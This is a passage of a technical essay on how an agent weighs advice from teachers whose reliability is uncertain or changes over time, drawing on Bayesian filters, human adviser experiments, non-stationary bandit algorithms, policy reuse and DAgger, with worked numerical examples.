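| Change in log-odds | −0.16 | −0.56 |
| New predicted accuracy | 65% | 55% |

When the agent considers an adviser volatile, it therefore lowers its trust much more after a mistake and raises it more after a later success.

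The filter then revises its estimate of volatility by comparing how far the belief moved, and how uncertain it still is, with the variance it had expected. For the stable adviser, a wrong recommendation gives a small positive surprise (+0.05), which raises the estimate slightly. A right one would have lowered it through a small negative surprise (−0.03). A run of unexpected mistakes raises the volatility estimate, and the agent learns faster. Fixed windows, discounting and tests for sudden change are simpler ways to address the same problem.

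### How people weigh an adviser

Diaconescu, Stecy and colleagues (2020), in *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, used this filter to study how people combine advice with their own experience. They recruited 48 people but excluded 10 from the analysis, mostly because of technical failures. In each of 160 rounds, participants predicted whether a lottery would draw a blue or a green card. They could use the colours drawn so far and a video of an adviser holding up a card of the recommended colour. They then wagered between 1 and 10 points, which they won if the prediction was correct and lost if it was wrong.

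The adviser had information that was right 80% of the time, but was paid to help at some stages and to mislead at others, so the advice was right in only 56% of rounds. The researchers varied both the advice and the more likely colour in stable and volatile phases, so that one could be stable while the other was volatile. In volatile phases, participants predicted less accurately. They also followed advice less often and wagered fewer points, particularly when the adviser was volatile.

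Diaconescu and colleagues compared nine models of these choices, combining three ways of learning with three ways of deciding. The learner was the full three-level filter, the same filter with its parameters fixed to represent optimal inference, or a two-level version with no estimate of volatility. Decisions were based on both sources, only the advice or only the cards. The full filter using both sources was the most likely to account for a given participant's behaviour, with a probability of 63%. The two-level filter using both sources came next with 15%, and none of the others exceeded 6%.

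In the winning model, the share of the weight that goes to advice is

ζ × P / (ζ × P + Q),

where P is the precision of the prediction from advice and Q that of the prediction from the cards. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability r, the precision is 1/[r(1 − r)]. Volatility doesn't appear in this formula. It acts earlier, by changing how fast r moves. The factor ζ represents a preference for advice regardless of its reliability, and a value of 1 would mean no preference. The average fitted value was about 2.8 (averaged on a logarithmic scale), which gives advice 74% of the weight when both sources are equally certain.

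This preference makes some sense, because the instructions told participants that the adviser would on average have better information than they did. The researchers note that, without a non-social comparison, they can't tell whether participants were responding to a person or merely to an indirect source of information.

To test whether tracking volatility was worthwhile, they simulated a player who ignored it. This player earned on average 21.6 points fewer than one who tracked it, a modest loss given that the first bonus required 380 points.

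An earlier experiment found the opposite tendency. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues, 2014) paired 16 players with 16 live advisers. The player saw a pie chart with the true odds of the lottery, between 55% and 75% for the more likely colour, and the adviser again had a hint that was right 80% of the time. Advisers earned their largest bonus if the player finished with 35 to 50 points and a smaller one if the player finished with 95 to 110, whereas the player's own bonuses began above 65. Advisers therefore had reason to help at first, then to mislead, and then to help again if the player passed 50 anyway. Nine of the 16 roughly followed this pattern, four helped throughout, and three tried to confuse the player from the start.

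The three-level filter was again the best of the models compared, this time 12, in a version where players also chose more erratically when they thought the adviser was volatile. On average, players gave the advice only 39% of the weight and the pie chart the rest, although the advice was right 74% of the time. In a control task, the adviser wore a blindfold and drew cards from visible decks, each of which was right either 80% or 20% of the time. Players who had worked out which decks were which could learn more from either kind than from the pie chart. Yet the weight on advice fell to 28%, and players predicted 64% of outcomes correctly, compared with 73% in the main task.

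### What a model of people can tell a designer

The winning model is the one that best predicts people's choices, and it could have won even if those choices had been consistently foolish. Mathys and colleagues describe the fitted parameters as each person's own approximation to optimal inference. In the 2020 experiment, the model fit people's behavior poorly when its parameters were fixed to represent optimal inference. The preference for advice in 2020, the preference for the pie chart in 2014 and the neglect of the card decks describe how the participants behaved, and a designer has no reason to build these tendencies into an agent.

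The simulated loss of 21.6 points is better evidence about how an agent ought to choose, because it compares two strategies by what they earn, but it applies to only one lottery with one schedule of changes. In the 2014 experiment, players who gave the advice more weight also predicted better. This is limited evidence that the extra weight helped, because players with helpful advisers were likely to do both.

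The winning formula is also not the best way to combine two sources, because it averages their predictions instead of multiplying odds as Bayes' rule does. With the numbers from the pump and no preference for advice, averaging gives A a 45% chance when the technician recommends B, which is close to the correct 41%. But when the technician also recommends A, averaging gives 64%, which is below the technician's own accuracy of 68%. Independent evidence from both sources should raise the chance to 76%. A designer could reasonably use the filter to track reliability and pass its predicted accuracy to Bayes' rule, after setting κ, ω and the top-level step size for the task.

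### A teacher with no record

With a uniform prior, a teacher without a record has a weight of ln(1/1) = 0, and the agent ignores it. A designer who wants the agent to use such a teacher from the start can instead consider how much the agent could gain if the advice is good and lose if it is bad. Researchers who study algorithms that use untrusted predictions call these two measures consistency and robustness. Consistency is how close the agent comes to the best possible result when the advice is perfect, and robustness is how close it comes when the advice is as bad as possible.

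*Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple rule called "drop or trust blindly". With probability τ, the agent takes the advice without examining it, provided its own method could have made the same choice. Otherwise it ignores the advice and uses its own method. If the agent alone fixes 60% of faults and τ is 0.5, it will fix 80% with a perfect teacher and 30% with one who is always wrong.

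The trade-off is much better in some problems, such as online matching, where an agent must immediately and permanently pair each arriving customer with a supplier who is still available. The best method without advice guarantees 63% of the largest possible number of pairs. The table gives the guarantees with advice, calculated from the formulas that Dallot and colleagues prove.

| Trust τ | Guarantee if all advice is perfect | Guarantee if all advice is bad |
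|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 50% |

The worst case never falls below 50% because any rule that pairs every customer it can will reach at least half the maximum. Beyond τ = 0.31, more trust therefore doesn't lower the worst case, but it can still weaken the guarantee when some of the advice is good and some is bad. With τ at 0.5, the guarantee beats the 63% available without advice only if less than 39% of the advice is bad.

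Bad advice can do more harm when choosing which pages to drop from a computer's cache. For a cache of 100 pages, the method without advice causes at most about 10 times the minimum number of cache misses. With advice and τ at 0.5, the limit is 4 times the minimum if the advice is perfect and about 21 times if it is bad.

Another way to hedge is to mix scores instead of tossing a coin. In Pokou (2026), *Learning-Augmented Online Allocation Under Unreliable Advice*, the agent adds a share 1 − α of the teacher's score for each option to a share α of a cautious fallback score, and picks the highest total. Its average loss per decision is at most

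2 × [(1 − α) × teacher's error + α × fallback's error].

This limit is always lowest at one of the extremes, so mixing makes sense only for an agent that doesn't know which error is smaller. Mixing gained little in Pokou's tests on film ratings. When the advice was systematically biased, the mixture earned 72.1% of the best possible reward, compared with 71.4% for the advice alone and 67.7% for recommending popular films.

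These guarantees don't require an estimate of the teacher's accuracy, which Dallot and colleagues argue is an advantage. An agent could test the teacher for a while, estimate how often it is wrong and set τ accordingly, but the estimate would mislead the agent if the teacher's accuracy then changed. Their guarantees hold over any stretch of the task, apart from a fixed allowance, so a separate procedure can monitor the teacher and adjust τ as evidence arrives. The analysis assumes that each piece of advice is good or bad independently at random, which leaves out a teacher who is consistently wrong about one kind of fault.

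## Keeping up when the teacher's reliability changes

An agent's record of a teacher can go out of date because the teacher gets better or worse at the same task, because the task changes, or because the agent's own learner improves with practice until it overtakes the teacher. The agent should discard different records in each case, so it helps to know which change has occurred.

### Finding out what has changed

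People's reliability can shift within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly clear) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper also reports that nine people paid to label simple images had passed the attention checks, but their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

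For the pump, the three cases leave different traces.

| What changed | Technician's success rate | Own learner's success rate | Success rate of each repair on each kind of fault | What to discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technician got worse | Falls | Steady | Steady | The technician's old results |
| The pump changed | Usually falls | Usually falls | Changes | All old results on the affected faults |
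| The own learner improved | Steady | Rises | Steady | The own learner's early results |

The fourth column is the best guide to whether the technician or the pump has changed, because it doesn't depend on who recommended the repair. If cleaning still fixes clogged filters as often as before, but the technician now recommends it for worn valves too, the technician has changed. If cleaning no longer fixes clogged filters, the pump has changed. The agent can only tell these cases apart if it can recognise the kinds of fault, at least afterwards, and has recent results from both sources. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) avoids the problem by assuming that the rule that makes an answer right stays fixed, although the experts' answers and costs may vary. Otherwise there would be no consistent standard for judging the experts.

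### How quickly an estimate can fall

Suppose the technician's advice has worked on 90% of faults for 1,000 rounds and then works on only 30%. The agent knows an alternative that works on 60%. It follows the technician in every round until its estimate of the technician's success rate falls to 60%.

Suppose a teacher's reliability drops from 90% to 30% after 1,000 rounds. With a lifetime average, the agent's expected estimate n rounds after the drop is (900 + 0.3n)/(1,000 + n), which takes 1,000 rounds to fall to 60%. A sliding window uses only the latest results. With a window of 100 rounds, the expected estimate reaches 60% after 50 rounds, when half the results in the window are new. Discounting multiplies the weight of every earlier result by a fixed factor each round. With a factor of 0.98, the expected estimate is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.98^n, which reaches 60% after about 35 rounds.

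| Estimate | Rounds to reach 60% | Successes lost meanwhile | Standard error before the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime average | 1,000 | 300 | 0.01 |
| Window of 100 rounds | 50 | 15 | 0.03 |
| Discount of 0.98 per round | 35 | 10 | 0.03 |

The windowed and discounted estimates are about equally noisy, because a discount of 0.98 gives as much precision as an average of 99 results. The discounted estimate reacts sooner to a change in the teacher's reliability because it gives the newest results the most weight.

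The extra noise does no harm here, since 90% is ten standard errors above 60%. It matters when the sources are close. If the technician's true rate were a steady 65%, a 100-round window would put it below 60% about one time in seven, while an average of 1,000 results would do so about one time in 2,000. The right amount of forgetting therefore depends on how often the teacher changes and how far apart the sources are. (The tournament winner's ageing formula set its discount from an estimated rate of change, and the hierarchical Gaussian filter adjusts its speed of learning to the volatility it infers.)

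Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) note in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* that gradual weighting can work better in practice than a hard restart when conditions drift slowly. Fatigue is probably a slow drift, whereas a replacement technician would be an abrupt change.

### Confidence bounds with a short memory

An agent can't decide when to try the other source from an estimate alone. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) builds the window and the discount into the upper confidence bound method. The window version computes each source's average and number of tries, n, from the last τ rounds only, and with UCB1's constant the bonus becomes √(2 ln τ / n). The discounted version uses discounted averages and counts instead.

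The window covers the last τ rounds, whichever source the agent followed in them. If the agent stops following the technician, the technician's results drop out of the window, the bonus grows and the agent tries the technician again. This helps the agent notice a recovery, but it also uses up rounds on a technician who hasn't recovered. With a 100-round window, if results match their averages, the agent will still follow a technician whose advice works 30% of the time in about 22 rounds of every 100, even though the alternative works 60% of the time. With a 1,000-round window, it will do so in about 8 of every 100, but old good results will take ten times as long to leave the window.

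Garivier and Moulines give a formula for the best window length, 2√(T ln T / C), where T is the number of rounds and C the number of changes. For 2,000 rounds, the window is 247 rounds with one change and 123 with four. With this window length, regret grows roughly as √(C × T × ln T), provided that the gaps between the sources don't shrink as the run gets longer. The designer has to know T and C beforehand.

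In one simulation, one arm's reward rate rose from 40% to 90% at round 3,000 and fell back at round 5,000, while the best alternative stayed at 50%. Ordinary UCB1 detected the rise very quickly because its estimate for that arm was still uncertain, but it took a very long time to stop choosing the arm after its rate fell. The window and discount versions returned to the better arm much sooner.

### Switching regret and weight sharing

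The regret measure used for EXP4 would not reveal any of this. In the 2,000-round example, the technician has 900 successes before the drop and 300 after it, for a total of 1,200, the same as the alternative. An agent that always follows the technician therefore has no regret against the best single source.

Switching regret uses a stronger benchmark, the best sequence of sources that changes source at most S times. The regret is that sequence's reward minus the agent's own. With S = 1, the best sequence follows the technician for 1,000 rounds and then the alternative, and gets 1,500 successes. The obedient agent's switching regret is 300.

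A count of changes is a poor measure of gradual drift. If the technician's reliability fell from 90% to 30% in 1,000 tiny steps, there would be 1,000 changes but a total variation of only 0.6. *Efficient Contextual Bandits in Non-stationary Worlds* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2017) gives a bound for each measure. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of actions, the bounds over T rounds are √(S × T) for S stable periods and V^(1/3) × T^(2/3) for a total variation of V. Over 2,000 rounds of this drift, the first is about 1,400 and the second about 134.

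EXP4 reacts slowly to a change for much the same reason as the lifetime average. With a learning rate of 0.1 and credits that match their averages, a lead of 0.3 per round would give the technician about ten trillion times the alternative's weight after 1,000 rounds. The alternative would need another 1,000 rounds to reach equal weight.

Fixed share, which Herbster and Warmuth introduced, adds one step. After the usual update, every source gives up a fraction α of its share of the weight, and the agent divides the total equally among all N sources. In the form given in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012), the new share is

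α/N + (1 − α) × (share after the usual update).

With α = 0.001, the alternative's share in the example settles at about 1.7% instead of shrinking towards zero. After the technician's decline, it reaches one half in only about 115 rounds. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) notes that α = 0 gives an ordinary Bayesian mixture and α = 1 gives a fixed mixture, which learns nothing.

Fixed share assumes that the agent sees how every source would have done. EXP3.S, from the paper that introduced EXP4, combines weight sharing with importance weighting, so it needs only the chosen arm's reward. Luo and colleagues describe Exp4.S, the corresponding version for sources that recommend actions. Both algorithms produce noisy credit estimates, so a single run may take much more or less than 115 rounds.

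Zhang (2026), in *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary*, gives the bound for EXP3.S with K arms as a constant times

(S + 1) × ln T / η + η × K × T,

where η is the learning rate. The first term is the price of learning again after each switch, and the second is the price of reacting to noise. The best η makes the total about √((S + 1) × K × T), apart from logarithms. This is nearly the best possible rate, but choosing η requires knowing S. The guarantee is also weak for short runs. With the constants that Garivier and Moulines quote, the bound for two sources, one change and 2,000 rounds is about 550, which is more than the 300 successes an agent would lose by never adapting.

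### What the newest results settle

If the designer doesn't know S, a single algorithm can't achieve the best rate for every S against an adversary that reacts to the agent's choices. Zhang proves that one can against an "oblivious" adversary, which fixes all the rewards in advance. The algorithm starts EXP3.S with a low learning rate. In a random half of the rounds, it tests whether shifting towards a single arm would have increased the reward over many overlapping time intervals. Once the accumulated improvement passes a threshold, it doubles the learning rate and restarts.

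A pump fits the oblivious case because it doesn't respond to the agent's strategy. However, the bound includes a factor of (ln T)⁴, so even without its constant, the bound for two sources and one switch exceeds the total number of rounds unless the run lasts more than a trillion rounds. The theorem shows what is possible in principle, but a designer who expects 20,000 faults can't rely on its guarantee.

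*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) studies how badly familiar rules can fail after a single change in rewards. "Belief inertia" means that old observations slow the agent's response to a change. In the paper's example for epsilon-greedy, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5, while a second gives 0 until the change and 1 afterwards. If the agent tried the second arm 50 times before the change, it needs 50 tries afterwards to bring that arm's average up to 0.5. More exploration doesn't solve the problem, because it also adds more zeros to the second arm's average before the change. For any epsilon, regret can be at least one eighth of the number of rounds.

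UCB has a less obvious weakness, which appears when all arms give no reward for a long time and then one starts to give 1 and the others a small amount. Before the change, the agent tries the arms equally often and its bonuses become small. If it tries one of the lower-reward arms first after the change, that arm's score rises above the others and can stay there for the rest of the run. With two arms and a long enough run, the expected regret is more than 15% of T.

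A sliding window limits inertia, but Mendelson and Tadmor prove that no window length removes the problem altogether. A short window keeps discarding the evidence that separates two similar arms, and a long one preserves misleading results after a change. For any window, the worst-case regret is at least

(K × ln T)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) / 20,

up to a limit of T/20. This grows faster than the bound for EXP3.S. It is compatible with the better rate that Garivier and Moulines proved, because the worst case here uses gaps between arms that shrink as the window and the run get longer. Nor does it make EXP3.S the better choice for the pump. With two sources and one change, the lower limit for windows doesn't overtake the known upper limit for EXP3.S until about a trillion rounds, and windows did better in the simulations by Garivier and Moulines.

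Trained models vary widely in how they respond to such reversals. *CogJev* (2026) tested decision models on a bandit in which the better arm changes. Three of them chose the new best arm in 37–55% of the first five trials after a reversal and in 83–91% of trials 15 to 19. Four others still chose it in only 43–55% of the later trials. Another, Minitaur, chose the same arm in all 800 trials, although the probability it reported for that arm varied from 56% to 93%, and better estimates don't help an agent whose choices never depend on them. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), small language models trained on the games of an ideal Bayesian player switched after failures about as often as that player would. Reinforcement learning then made them more decisive without making them less likely to switch after failures.

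### Detecting a change and starting again

An agent that uses a window or a discount forgets at a constant rate, even when nothing has changed. It could instead keep everything until it finds evidence of a change. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) combines a version of the upper confidence bound method with a likelihood-ratio test. The agent splits a source's record at every possible point and measures how much better separate success rates for the two parts fit the record than a single rate does. If the best split improves the fit by more than a set threshold, the agent erases the record and starts again.

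Suppose the technician had 900 successes in 1,000 rounds and then 3 in the next 10. This record is about 25,000 times more likely under two success rates, one for each stretch, than under a single rate. If the second stretch reaches 20 rounds with 6 successes, the factor is over 400 million. The threshold has to be high because the agent often tests many ways of dividing the record, but a drop this large will still cross it within about 20 rounds. A decline from 65% to 55% would take more than 900 rounds to produce as much evidence as those first 10. Such a decline does less harm per round, but 900 rounds is a long time for it to go unnoticed.

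The test doesn't require the number of changes or the smallest change worth detecting as inputs, unlike two earlier methods, CUSUM-UCB and M-UCB. Besson and colleagues prove a bound of order √(K × C × T × ln T) divided by the square of the smallest change. This division multiplies the bound by about 3 if the smallest change is 0.6 and by 100 if it is 0.1. The bound is therefore useful mainly when changes are large, although their simulations also gave favourable results in harder cases.

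After an alarm, the agent can erase one source's record (a local restart) or every record (a global restart). A local restart suits a technician who has got worse, and a global one suits a pump that has changed. Levy, Touitou and Rosenberg (2026), in *Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes*, offer a compromise for cases where the designer can sort the sources into classes that tend to change together, so that an alarm in one class leaves the records of the others intact. With one technician who changes 9 times and 19 sources that never change, their regret bound is about half that of a method with global restarts, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. One version of the algorithm does not require knowing how often each class changes.

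Requiring evidence of a change before forgetting anything can also increase regret. *When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?* (Gulati, Wang and Au, 2026) describes a method that keeps a lifetime record for each arm and a second record that covers about 200 rounds. The short record can influence choices only after a statistical test has found a change. In 1,820 simulated problems without changes, the test gave a false alarm for only one arm, and average regret was 0.012 per round, compared with 0.029 when the short record could influence choices immediately. In 16,380 problems with changes, the test again lowered regret, from 0.054 to 0.039. But on a second set of changing problems, based on earlier research, it raised regret from 0.141 to 0.153. A designer who expects long stable periods has good reason to require the test, but should check it on the kind of change the agent is likely to face.

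When a teacher's reliability changes on a schedule, the time may predict it better than the teacher's latest results. Mou and colleagues trained a system to decide whether to classify an image itself or pass it to a simulated expert, whose accuracy varied over a session as a real annotator's had. A network that learned this pattern was 0.9 to 3.3 points more accurate than a system that ignored time. Without any information about the expert's recent results, the network's accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Recent results mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. If a technician always tires in the afternoon, a separate record of their reliability for each part of the day may be enough.

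### Noticing that a dropped teacher has recovered

While the agent follows the technician, every fault provides new evidence, so the agent soon notices a decline. Once it stops following the technician, it gets no new evidence. If it tries the technician in only 5% of rounds, it needs 1,000 rounds to collect 50 new results. If the technician had already recovered to 90%, the agent would miss 285 successes by not following them in the other 950 or so rounds.

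Garivier and Moulines prove that some version of this problem is unavoidable. If a rule's regret on a problem without changes is R, then its regret on some problem with two changes is at least of order T/R. Standard UCB rarely tries poor arms, so its regret is only of order ln T when nothing changes, but it can take a long time to notice that an arm has improved. Change detection doesn't help with an arm the agent never tries, and the method of Gulati and colleagues doesn't force exploration, so it can miss a recovery altogether.

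The agent therefore has to probe, meaning that it occasionally follows the dropped teacher to see how it does. Suppose that it probes in a share x of rounds and needs 50 results to notice a recovery. Each probe of a 30% technician costs 0.3 successes compared with the 60% alternative, and each round of delay after a recovery to 90% also costs 0.3. If there is one recovery in T rounds, late in the run, the total cost is about

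0.3 × x × T + 0.3 × 50/x.

The total loss is lowest when x = √(50/T). For one recovery in 20,000 rounds, the best rate is 5%, and the total loss is about 600 successes. For one recovery in 2,000 rounds, the best rate is about 16%. Besson and colleagues describe the same square-root pattern, probing each arm about once every √(K × T / C) rounds.

The agent needs fewer probes if it tries to detect only a large recovery. If it returns to the technician after at least 8 successes in 10 consecutive probes, it has a 93% chance of returning to one who is 90% reliable and about a 1 in 600 chance of returning to one who is 30% reliable. At a probing rate of 5%, 10 probes take 200 rounds.

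Levy and colleagues turn this into a schedule called exponential backfill, in which the agent runs short, frequent checks for large improvements. Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many probes, so the agent starts that check half as often. The probe quotas in the proof are far too large for the pump, since even the shortest check would take 288 probes in a run of 2,000 faults with two sources. A designer could use much smaller quotas in the same proportions.

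Probes should also be spread out, because a change can go unnoticed during a long gap between them. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (Li and Li, 2025) considers an agent that can see the reward in only a limited number of rounds. Its method reserves some of these observations for checks on different timescales, and makes extra observations whenever the agent has used fewer than a steady pace would allow. The method's regret falls with the cube root of the number of observations, so halving regret takes eight times as many.

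### Scoring advice without following it

Probing lowers the agent's expected reward only because the agent acts on advice it expects to be bad. Sometimes it can judge the advice without acting on it. In the version of the pump example where exactly one of two repairs works each time, the result of either repair shows whether the technician was right. If the technician keeps making recommendations, the agent can score them while choosing the other repair, and it will have 50 fresh results after 50 rounds instead of after 1,000.

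*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) separates asking an expert from using the answer. If the agent learns the right answer in every round but sees the expert's answer only when it asks, it can score its own prediction every time but the expert's only in the rounds when it asked. In the system Mou and colleagues describe, asking the expert means following its answer. The system learns whether the expert was right only on the cases it hands over, so if it rarely hands any over, it can't notice when the expert becomes reliable again. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case to check.

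This shortcut mostly stops working when the agent sees only the result of the repair it chose. Suppose the agent replaces the valve in 95% of rounds and cleans the filter in the other 5%. When the technician recommends replacing the valve, the agent can usually score the advice, but the advice would not have changed its choice. When the technician recommends cleaning the filter, the agent can score the advice in only 5% of those rounds, the same rate as before. To learn whether the technician is right when they disagree, the agent still has to try the technician's repair.

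## Whose action to take at each step of a longer task

With single repairs, the agent can follow the technician on one fault and its own learner on the next, and neither choice affects the other. In a task with several steps, the value of a recommendation also depends on who acts afterwards. Suppose the technician recommends taking the valve apart. If the technician then finishes the job, the repair succeeds 90% of the time, but if the agent has to reassemble the valve alone, it succeeds only 20% of the time. The agent could instead clean the filter, which works 60% of the time. If the technician stays to finish the job with probability x, taking the valve apart works with probability 0.2 + 0.7x, so the agent should follow the advice only if x is above 4/7 (about 57%).

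Switching too often between two plans can also ruin them, even if each would have worked alone. Suppose a robot faces the middle of a wall, five steps from either end. One teacher always recommends going left and the other right. Following either teacher would get the robot round the wall in 5 steps, but tossing a coin at every step to choose between them takes 25 on average, because the robot keeps undoing its own progress. If the ends are 20 steps away, the average is 400.

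An article from the Stanford AI Lab describes the same problem in a simulated robot arm with one teacher for picking up a cube and another for placing it. When the arm chose at random among the two teachers and its own policy, it wavered between the cube and the goal. Following one teacher for too long also failed, because the teacher for picking up is no help once the arm is holding the cube. The arbitration rule therefore has to determine both which source to follow and for how long.

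### Reusing an old policy

*Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Fernández and Veloso, 2006) gives an early rule that covers all three choices. The teacher is a policy that the agent learned earlier for a similar task. At the first step of each attempt at the new task, the agent follows the old policy with probability 1, and this probability is multiplied by 0.95 after every step. When the agent doesn't follow the old policy, it either takes the action that its new policy rates highest or picks one at random.

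After 14 steps, the probability of following the old policy is 0.95^14, or 49%. If the agent chose at random in 10% of the remaining cases, it would act on its new policy 46% of the time and at random 5% of the time. Fernández and Veloso used more randomness. In the remaining cases, their agent chose at random with a probability equal to its current probability of following the old policy, which gives the following shares.

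| Steps taken | Old policy | New policy's best action | Random action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 | 49% | 26% | 25% |
| 45 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| 90 | 1% | 98% | 1% |

This schedule works well when an old policy is a good guide to the first part of the route. The test was a simulated office of 24 by 21 squares, where tasks differed only in the position of the goal. An old policy for another goal in the same room brings the agent close to the new goal, which the agent can then find through its own actions. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, so an agent that needed 31 steps scored about 0.2.

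With an old policy for the same room, the average score passed 0.15 within 100 episodes and was about 0.2 after 400. An agent that learned from scratch and always took its highest-rated action reached almost 0.1 after 2,000 episodes. One that shifted gradually from random to highest-rated actions did better. With old policies for very different goals, the average stayed below 0.05, worse than with no teacher.

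The agent therefore needs to find out which old policy to reuse. It tracks each policy's average return W over the episodes that used it. For each new episode, it picks one of the old policies or the new one, with probability proportional to e^(τ × W). τ starts at 0, which makes all the policies equally likely, and rises by 0.05 per episode. If two policies have average returns of 0.20 and 0.05, the agent is about twice as likely to pick the better one in episode 100, 20 times as likely in episode 400 and 3 million times as likely in episode 2,000.

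When the library of old policies contained a similar one, the average score passed 0.1 within 500 episodes and 0.25 by the end. Without one, the agent did about as well as the agent that learned from scratch by taking its highest-rated actions, so it had at least learned not to use the old policies.

The agent also kept its library small by storing a new policy only if reusing the best old one had scored less than a set fraction of the new policy's score. With that fraction at 0.25, the library held about 14 policies after 50 tasks, close to the number of rooms in the office (15).

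### Old policies as the arms of a bandit

*Clustering Markov Decision Processes For Continual Transfer* (Mahmud, Hawasly and colleagues, 2013) objects that the goal of this rule "was not defined concretely". Even if the library contains the best possible policy for the new task, the agent drifts away from it in every reuse episode. The selection formula is intuitive but isn't tied to a benchmark.

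Their own goal is low regret over a run of T episodes, both against every old policy and against ordinary reinforcement learning. This turns policy reuse into a bandit problem, in which each old policy is an arm, the agent's own learner is another arm, and one pull lasts a whole episode. Their algorithm, EXP-3-Transfer, adapts the exponential weights of EXP3. With c old policies, its average regret per episode is at most

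2.63 × √((c + 1) × ln(c + 1) / T)

of the largest possible difference in return. Over 2,000 episodes, that is 17% with 4 old policies and 83% with 50, so a large library leaves the guarantee almost empty. Mahmud and colleagues respond by grouping earlier tasks according to how well the best policy for one does on another, and keeping one policy per group.

EXP-3-Transfer also drops an old policy once its record is clearly worse than another's. This is safe because an old policy doesn't change, so its average return on the new task is fixed. The agent's own learner may still improve, so the algorithm never drops it. Without this step, EXP-3-Transfer could not beat the 2006 rule in experiments, despite its guarantee. The guarantee treats the learner's returns as fixed in advance, so, like EXP4's, it doesn't account for what more practice would have achieved.

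*An Optimal Online Method of Selecting Source Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) identifies a different fault in the 2006 rule. When an agent picks its new policy for an episode, it makes no random choices in that episode, so it explores only in episodes where it reuses an old policy. Those episodes die out soon after the new policy starts to score better than the old ones. The agent may then settle on a policy that is better than its teachers but not optimal.

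In the 2018 method, the agent's own learner chooses randomly in 10% of its steps. The share of episodes that reuse an old policy falls on a schedule, to one half at episode 1,500 and 27% at episode 4,000. UCB1 chooses which old policy to use in those episodes, and the agent mixes that policy's actions only with random ones. UCB1's guarantee assumes that each old policy's average return stays fixed, but mixing in the agent's own best actions would raise those returns as the agent improved. In the same kind of simulated office, the learned policy scored above 0.3 within 500 episodes, sooner than under the 2006 rule.

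UCB1 finds the old policy that earns the most reward when mixed with random actions. The agent might learn more from a different old policy, although in the office the one that earns the most is probably also the best to learn from.

Some tasks are too short for the agent to learn anything new. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives the example of a museum display that has to adapt to each visitor before the visitor gives up. The paper's agent only chooses among stored policies, but it has a record of how each did on earlier types of task. Suppose one policy succeeds on 90% of attempts at tasks of type X and 20% at type Y, and the agent considers the two types equally likely. If the policy fails once, the probability that the task is of type X drops to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11%. After that one failure, the agent can switch to the policy that did best on type Y,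 even though it has never tried that policy on the present task. An ordinary bandit rule would have to test each policy separately.

### Training on the states the student reaches

All of these methods choose one source of actions for a whole episode, at most fading it out on a preset schedule. The choice of who acts at each step also determines which situations the student learns about. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains the student on recordings of the teacher. Suppose the student copies the teacher correctly in 99% of steps but has never seen how the teacher recovers from a mistake. If one mistake puts it off course for good, it will spend about 37 steps of a 100-step task off course, and about 114 steps of a 200-step task. A student that could recover at the next step would spend only about 1 step off course in the shorter task and 2 in the longer one.

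DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", supplies the missing lessons. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in 2011, and Santana describes it as the interactive extension of behavioural cloning. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Teacher and student share control. At each step the agent takes the teacher's action with probability β and the student's otherwise.
2. The teacher names the action it would have taken in every state they visited, including those where the student acted.
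3. The student trains on these answers together with all those from earlier rounds.
4. The designer lowers β for the next round.

The action the student takes and the action it learns from can therefore come from different sources. Early on, the teacher's share of control keeps the untrained student out of states that a competent one would never reach. As β falls, more of the training examples come from states the student reaches by itself, including those that follow its own mistakes. DAgger needs an answer from the teacher for every state visited, which matters if the number of questions is limited. It also ignores rewards, so it doesn't train the student to do better than the teacher.

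Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016), in *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, kept the shared control but let the student learn from rewards. They merge several teachers into one by majority vote in each state, and recommend that the teacher's share should decay exponentially. Their bound on regret is the bound for the learner alone multiplied by

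1 − β + ρβ,

where ρ is the teacher's regret divided by the learner's, and β is the smallest share of control that the teacher has in any round. With β at one half, a teacher with a fifth of the learner's regret lowers the bound by 40%, and a teacher with three times the learner's regret doubles it. But if the teacher's share decays towards zero, so does β, and the bound then promises almost no benefit from even a perfect teacher. The majority vote is another weak point. If only one teacher in three knows what to do in a given state, the other two can outvote it.

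### Choosing at every step, with some commitment

In *AC-Teach*, Kurenkov, Mandlekar and colleagues (2019) designed a rule for teachers who each know only part of a task. They call a teacher partial if its advice is useful only in some states. One teacher contradicts another if following it sets back the other's plan, as with the robot at the wall. A set of teachers is insufficient if no combination of them can complete the task, so the agent has to learn the rest itself.

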